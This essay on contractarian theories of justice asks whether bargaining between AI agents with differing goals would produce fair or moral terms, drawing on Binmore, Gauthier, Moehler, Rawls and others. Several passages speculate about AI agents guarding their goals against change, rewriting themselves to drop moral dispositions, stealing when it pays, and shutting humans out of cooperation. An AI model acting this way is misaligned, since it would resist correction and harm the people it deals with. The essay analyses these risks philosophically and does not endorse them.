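Ken Binmore's *Natural Justice* (2005) is mainly an explanation of fairness. The folk theorem allows a huge number of equilibria, and our foraging ancestors had no leaders to choose one for them. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), Binmore argues that fairness evolved to solve this problem. In *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), he compares fairness to the rule about which side of the road to drive on. The rule differs between countries, but having one matters more than which one it is.

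Binmore's account starts with insurance. A vampire bat that doesn't feed for about sixty hours is likely to die, so bats share blood with roostmates that have shared with them. Two human foragers who agree to share food don't know which of them will be lucky tomorrow, so each wants terms that would be tolerable either way. Binmore thinks people at first imagined only being unlucky themselves, and later learned to imagine being someone else. He guesses that this sometimes happened by mistake. For example, people treated strangers as relatives, and the habit survived where it was also an equilibrium among strangers. AI agents that understood their situation perfectly might not make such mistakes, so they might never get beyond insurance.

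In Binmore's theory, a division is fair if each side's gain over the status quo is proportional to a weight that its society gives it:

gain of A / weight of A = gain of B / weight of B.

Suppose A and B can peacefully divide 100 units, while fighting would leave A with 50 and B with 10. Peace therefore yields 40 more units than fighting. If custom gives B twice A's weight in dividing this gain, B gets two thirds of it, and the fair division is about 63 for A and 37 for B.

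But Binmore expects the weights to change over time until the fair division matches the Nash bargaining solution, which is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. He treats this solution as a prediction of what rational agents would agree to if each used all its bargaining power. Here it is 70 to 30, so A would eventually get the same share from fairness as from hard bargaining. Binmore accepts this, and says that fairness norms that work are a way to balance power rather than a substitute for it.

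Some evidence suggests that human moral judgement follows power to some extent. Le Pargneux and Cushman point out in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power* that a party with better alternatives usually gets a better deal. If people judge actions by what the parties would have agreed to, their judgements should reflect this, and the paper reports that they do.

Binmore assumes that people are purely self-regarding, so his explanation requires foragers to have monitored each other well enough to catch anyone who cheated. Seabright (2006) argues in *The evolution of fairness norms* that such effective monitoring makes it hard to explain why people evolved intuitions about justice at all. AI agents that could read one another's internal states could likewise catch cheaters, so they might cooperate very reliably without developing anything like a sense of justice.

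### Bargaining without gains made by force

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier sought to defend, and not only explain, the traditional idea of morality as a rational and impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest. He used constrained maximization to explain why a rational agent would keep a fair agreement. He also needed to say which agreements are fair, and this depends on where the bargaining starts.

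Suppose agents A and B would each produce 10 units a period alone. A spends 2 units on attacking B and takes 4 from it, while B spends 3 on defence. A ends up with 12 and B with 3. If they stopped fighting and traded, they would have 22 between them, a gain of 7.

The economist James Buchanan would start the bargaining from the results of this conflict. If A and B split the gain equally, A gets 15.5 and B gets 6.5. B is better off than before, but A is still profiting from its attacks. Gauthier rejected both this starting point and John Harsanyi's, which is what each side would get if both carried out their threats. Gauthier thought the starting point must exclude anything an agent gained by making others worse off. He called this rule the proviso and adapted it from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who said that people who take land should leave "enough, and as good" for others. Under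 the proviso, A and B both start from 10, and trade leaves them with 11 each.

This looks much more like morality, but A would need a reason to accept it. Gauthier answered that B wouldn't willingly keep the other deal. *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), a post on the blog Crawl Across the Ocean, quotes what he would tell a robber who then offered terms: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." According to *Gauthier and Nozick on Property*, he also argued that the threat to resume fighting is unreal, because fighting would benefit nobody, and that giving in to one predator encourages others.

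In this example, however, A's threat is real, because A gets 12 by fighting and only 11 under the proviso. If B insists on equal terms, A does better to attack again. If A lost 4 units in the attacks instead of 2, it would get only 10 by fighting, and Gauthier's terms would be in its interest. The proviso therefore appeals to a selfish agent mainly when it can't gain more by force. The point about encouraging others is more persuasive when there are many agents, since to deter C and D, B might rationally refuse A's demands. But *Gauthier and Nozick on Property* notes that even if rational agents refuse to bargain from a coercive starting point, they won't necessarily accept Gauthier's distribution.

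*Providing for Rights* explains why contractarians are drawn to rules like this. If the contract starts from the real world, earlier predation may make it rational to accept an unjust agreement. Gauthier avoids this by starting from a situation in which the bargainers have never violated each other's rights. But those rights then can't be a product of the bargain, so at least part of what makes the terms fair comes from the starting point.

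### Terms for agents that share no morality

The theory in Michael Moehler's *Minimal Morality* (2018) may be the one best suited to AI agents with very different goals. Moehler (2019) describes it as a theory for societies that may include liberal agents, nonliberal agents, and agents that we wouldn't ordinarily consider moral at all. At its first level, agents who share moral ideals can use them to settle their disputes. At the second, where agents share no moral ideals and would otherwise fight, Moehler proposes a "weak principle of universalization". Each side should let its opponent start from a minimum standard of living, if the disputed goods allow it, and the two should then divide the rest according to their bargaining power.

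Moehler thinks that prudent agents who strongly prefer peace to violence would want to guarantee the minimum, because an agent left without enough to live on will fight for it. The guarantee would then come from prudence alone, which would help the coexistence argument a great deal.

Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, built a formal model of this argument and found that it fails. In the earlier example with 100 units, A would get 50 from a fight and B would get 10. Ordinary Nash bargaining gives A 70 and B 30. Messina and Wiens interpret Moehler's principle as moving an extra amount from A to B, equal to the gap between B's minimum and what B would get from fighting.

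| B's minimum | Nash bargaining (A / B) | Moehler's principle (A / B) | What A gets by fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 / 30 | 60 / 40 | 50 |
| 35 | 70 / 30 | 45 / 55 | 50 |

In the first row, Nash bargaining already gives B more than its minimum. B has no need to fight, so A has no reason to give up 10 units. In the second row, Nash bargaining leaves B below its minimum, but Moehler's principle would leave A with less than it could get by fighting. Messina and Wiens prove that whenever Nash bargaining leaves the weaker side below its minimum, the stronger side would rather fight than accept Moehler's terms.

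A more modest guarantee could avoid this objection. If A raised B's share from 30 to 35, A would keep 65, which is still better than fighting. But B's threat to fight for the extra 5 isn't very believable, because B would get only 10 from a fight. To make the threat believable, B would have to commit itself to fighting, which agents with readable code might be able to do.

Moehler could also reply that a guaranteed minimum makes B more productive. In the second row, A would prefer the principle to fighting if it raised the total from 100 to more than 110. But A would prefer the principle to the ordinary 70/30 deal only if the total rose above 150. Messina and Wiens note that some other concession might increase output just as much.

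### Stable but unjust

Even if A and B both want peace, many divisions would be stable. In Messina and Wiens's model, any division that gives A more than 50 and B more than 10 can be an equilibrium. If A expects B to insist on 45, A does better to accept 55 than to fight, even though A is stronger and would prefer 70. Bargaining power may help the agents settle on one of these divisions, but it isn't what makes a division rational.

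This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to justify a rule by its stability. A division of 51 to 49 is stable, and so is 89 to 11. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an arrangement that gave A 4 a round and B 1.5 was also stable. If stability made a rule right, all of these would be right, even those that contradict each other.

A contractarian could reply that morality doesn't have to choose a single rule. Cato Unbound's *Moral Equilibria* (2011) argues that philosophy can identify a set of acceptable equilibria, but that expecting it to find the only acceptable one is hopelessly utopian. How a society settles on one equilibrium from the set is then a separate question. This seems reasonable for rules like which side of the road to drive on, and perhaps for many questions about property. But if we think a 51/49 split is acceptable and an 89/11 split is not, we still need a reason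 other than stability.

Binmore says that he has no source of moral authority, but that nobody else has one either. He regards his hopes for a better society as accidents of his upbringing, but thinks that people with similar hopes can still work together to change things. He also doubts that calling for the abolition of slavery would have helped in classical times, when even Aristotle thought that some people were natural slaves. That may be right as advice to reformers. However, most people think that ancient slavery was wrong even while it was stable, and Binmore's theory can explain this belief but doesn't imply that it's true. His position is consistent, but he gives up on using the bargain to justify anything.

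### When the balance shifts

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls used the term "modus vivendi" for a peace that depends on the balance of power. One of his examples is toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Each side thought a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so each would have stopped tolerating the other if it had become dominant. Rawls contrasted this with an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different outlooks support the same principles for moral reasons of their own. They would keep supporting those principles even if their side became stronger.

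For example, suppose A and B have agreed on 70/30. A then develops better weapons, so that a fight would leave it with 80 and B with 5. If A and B care only about their own payoffs, A will no longer accept 70. Nash bargaining now gives A 87.5 and B 12.5, and neither would have grounds to complain about the new terms. If A had a moral commitment to the old agreement, it would keep to 70 even though it would lose at least 10 by doing so.

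One reply is that a good agreement can allow for changes in power. Two agents that take turns being stronger may share equally throughout, as long as neither becomes too secure in its advantage. Such an agreement is still a modus vivendi, though it can survive many shifts in power. It fails when power shifts further than the agents allowed for, which is when the weaker agent most needs it.

Rawls was more hopeful. He thought that people might at first accept liberal principles reluctantly, to stop fighting, and gradually come to value them for their own sake. Something like this seems to have happened with religious toleration, but it happened because people's values changed as they lived together. An AI normally has a reason to protect its goals from change, so even a very long peace might leave it as willing to attack as it was at the start. Agents that learned their values from one another,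 as people do, would be more likely to make the kind of progress Rawls described.

### Real uncertainty and the veil of ignorance

Agents that don't know who will be strongest resemble the people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, but their uncertainty doesn't necessarily make the coexistence argument's terms fair. Their uncertainty is real, while people behind the veil, as Binmore points out, only pretend that they might turn out to be someone else. The difference is easy to miss in his main example of real uncertainty, where each forager is equally likely to be the lucky one, but it becomes obvious when the odds are uneven.

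Suppose A and B are about to find out which of them is stronger, and without an agreement the stronger one will take everything. A has a chance p of being the stronger, and both agents value a share x at √x. Without an agreement, A's expected payoff is p and B's is 1 − p. So A will accept a guaranteed share a only if √a ≥ p, which means

a ≥ p².

Similarly, B needs a share of at least (1 − p)². Both can do better than their minimum by agreeing, because both dislike risk. The table shows the result when the gains are divided according to the Nash bargaining solution.

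| A's chance of being stronger | Smallest share A will accept | Agreement under real uncertainty (A / B) | Agreement behind a veil (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| 60% | 36% | 61 / 39 | 50 / 50 |
| 70% | 49% | 72 / 28 | 50 / 50 |
| 90% | 81% | 92 / 8 | 50 / 50 |

The agents' shares closely follow their odds of being strong. If both agents had insatiable goals, the shares would match the odds exactly, because A would accept no less than p and B no less than 1 − p. So real uncertainty makes terms fair only if the agents are equally likely to be strong. An agent with a 90% chance of winning still faces uncertainty but has little to insure against.

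Behind the veil, neither party knows whether it is A or B, so it can't use A's better odds to ask for more. Rawls thought that the parties should make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi thought that they should assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximize their expected payoff. Here both methods lead to equal shares, whatever A's odds are. (If the agents had insatiable goals, Harsanyi's method would be indifferent between all divisions, while Rawls's would still choose equality.)

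The veil gives the more attractive result, but an agent that knows its odds may ask why it should care what it would have chosen without knowing them. Rawls answers that people who already regard one another as free and equal want terms that don't depend on luck or strength. He wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice, and criticized Braithwaite's analysis of Luke and Matthew on these grounds. But this regard for others as equals is a moral commitment. An agent has no reason to step behind the veil unless it already has that commitment, in which case it doesn't need the coexistence argument to make it moral.

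Whom a veil of ignorance protects also depends on whom the AIs imagine they could be. If each AI imagines that it could be any of the AIs, it will want to protect the weak ones, but it still has no reason to protect humans.

### Agents with nothing to offer

The philosopher Allen Buchanan objected in 1990 to what he called justice as reciprocity, the view that we owe justice only to those who can contribute to cooperation or disrupt it. He contrasted it with subject-centred justice, which bases a person's rights on features of that person, such as their needs, even if the person is neither useful nor dangerous to anyone. He pointed out that the ability to contribute depends partly on how society organizes cooperation. Someone who can't read may contribute fully to a farming village and very little to an office. If AI agents changed how they traded until humans could no longer take part, justice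 as reciprocity would let the agents cite that exclusion as grounds for owing humans nothing.

Brian Barry made a similar objection in *Theories of Justice* (1989). If justice depends on roughly equal power, it stops applying when one side becomes overwhelmingly strong. Barry rejected this conclusion because we usually think justice matters most in those circumstances.

Gauthier largely accepted the consequence, writing that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Other contractarians have tried to include more of them. Vanderschraaf showed that a rule protecting the helpless can be stable, though selfish agents writing the rules would probably leave the helpless out. Moehler can say that his weak principle was not meant to be the whole of morality, and that people who share moral ideals can protect whomever they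 like. *The Weak Principle of Universalization and the Vulnerable* (2019) examines how well the principle protects animals and the weakest members of society, including people who are weak because of past injustice. The worry about past injustice seems especially hard to answer, because the principle divides everything above the minimum by bargaining power, regardless of its source.

The best reply to Buchanan and Barry is probably that telling a powerful agent that humans have needs won't move it if it doesn't care. Moehler argues in *Contractarianism* that, in certain conditions, contractarianism is the only defensible approach that can secure lasting peaceful cooperation to everyone's benefit. He may be right, but Buchanan and Barry were asking what the strong owe the weak, and the strong can owe something they have no selfish reason to provide. The reply shows that their view of justice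 is hard to enforce, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

### The wrong kind of reason

Suppose A permanently deletes B, and other agents then refuse to deal with A. A contractarian can explain that this was foolish because A lost valuable partners. But if the deletion was wrong, the reason surely has something to do with B. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), H. A. Prichard made the general version of this objection. He argued that convincing someone that doing their duty is to their advantage may make them want to do it, but doesn't show that they ought to.

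Contractarians can reply that advantage doesn't have to be the motive. Parents teach children to keep promises because promises are useful, and the children grow up to keep them without thinking about usefulness each time. Similarly, an agent might adopt a constrained disposition for selfish reasons and then keep its agreements simply because it made them, which is closer to acting from duty.

This reply answers the objection about A's motives quite well. But Prichard could still ask why the practice is right, and he would raise the same objection if the answer were again that it is advantageous. The difference matters in practice when A could safely rewrite itself to remove the disposition. A should do so if advantage is the only reason for the disposition, but not if A was right to leave B alone for B's sake.

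In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) apply a related distinction of Kant's to current AI. They argue that language models act in accordance with duty but not for the sake of duty, because training teaches them to produce outputs that fit our norms without understanding those norms well enough to produce similar norms themselves. A stable bargain between AIs could likewise guarantee that they behave as morality requires, at least towards each other, without making them care whether they do.

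### Moral rules as shortcuts

Millidge describes rules such as "do not steal" as shortcuts for agents that can't work out every case. In this account, later generations refine the rules into abstract theories like utilitarianism and Kantianism. *Resource-rational contractualism* offers a similar account of human moral psychology, in which apparently separate ways of thinking about morality all help people with limited resources find agreements that benefit everyone.

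If an agent follows a rule against stealing only to avoid checking each case, it has reason to keep the rule only while checking uses more than it gains. Suppose the agent can steal in every period, and in 1% of periods stealing would gain it 2 units after any retaliation. Checking every case would then gain it an average of 0.02 units per period. If each check uses 0.05 units of resources, the agent should follow the rule and never steal. If computing becomes ten times more efficient, each check uses only 0.005 units, and the agent should start looking for the exceptions. It would still cooperate in the other 99% of cases, but it would be acting on a forecast of when stealing benefits it instead of a moral rule.

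Two things could slow this down. First, other agents would also get better at calculating, which would make them harder to predict and might mean that checking for exceptions still takes a lot of computation. Second, other agents could read the agent's decision rule and refuse to deal with anyone who looks for exceptions. The agent could then easily lose more than 0.02 per period in trade, and if so it would do better to keep the rule, however little computation checking took. The rule would then be a commitment that others rely on rather than a shortcut, and even an agent with unlimited computing power could have a use for it.

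A stable bargain would preserve reciprocity, though perhaps not what we value about it. A commenter on Millidge's talk could imagine a society of machines with its own versions of trust, reputation and even affection, but saw no reason to be confident that these would extend to humans. The commenter compared such machines to corporations, whose reputations and kept agreements are useful. But the commenter doesn't care about corporations for their own sake, and thought a world containing only corporations would be dead.
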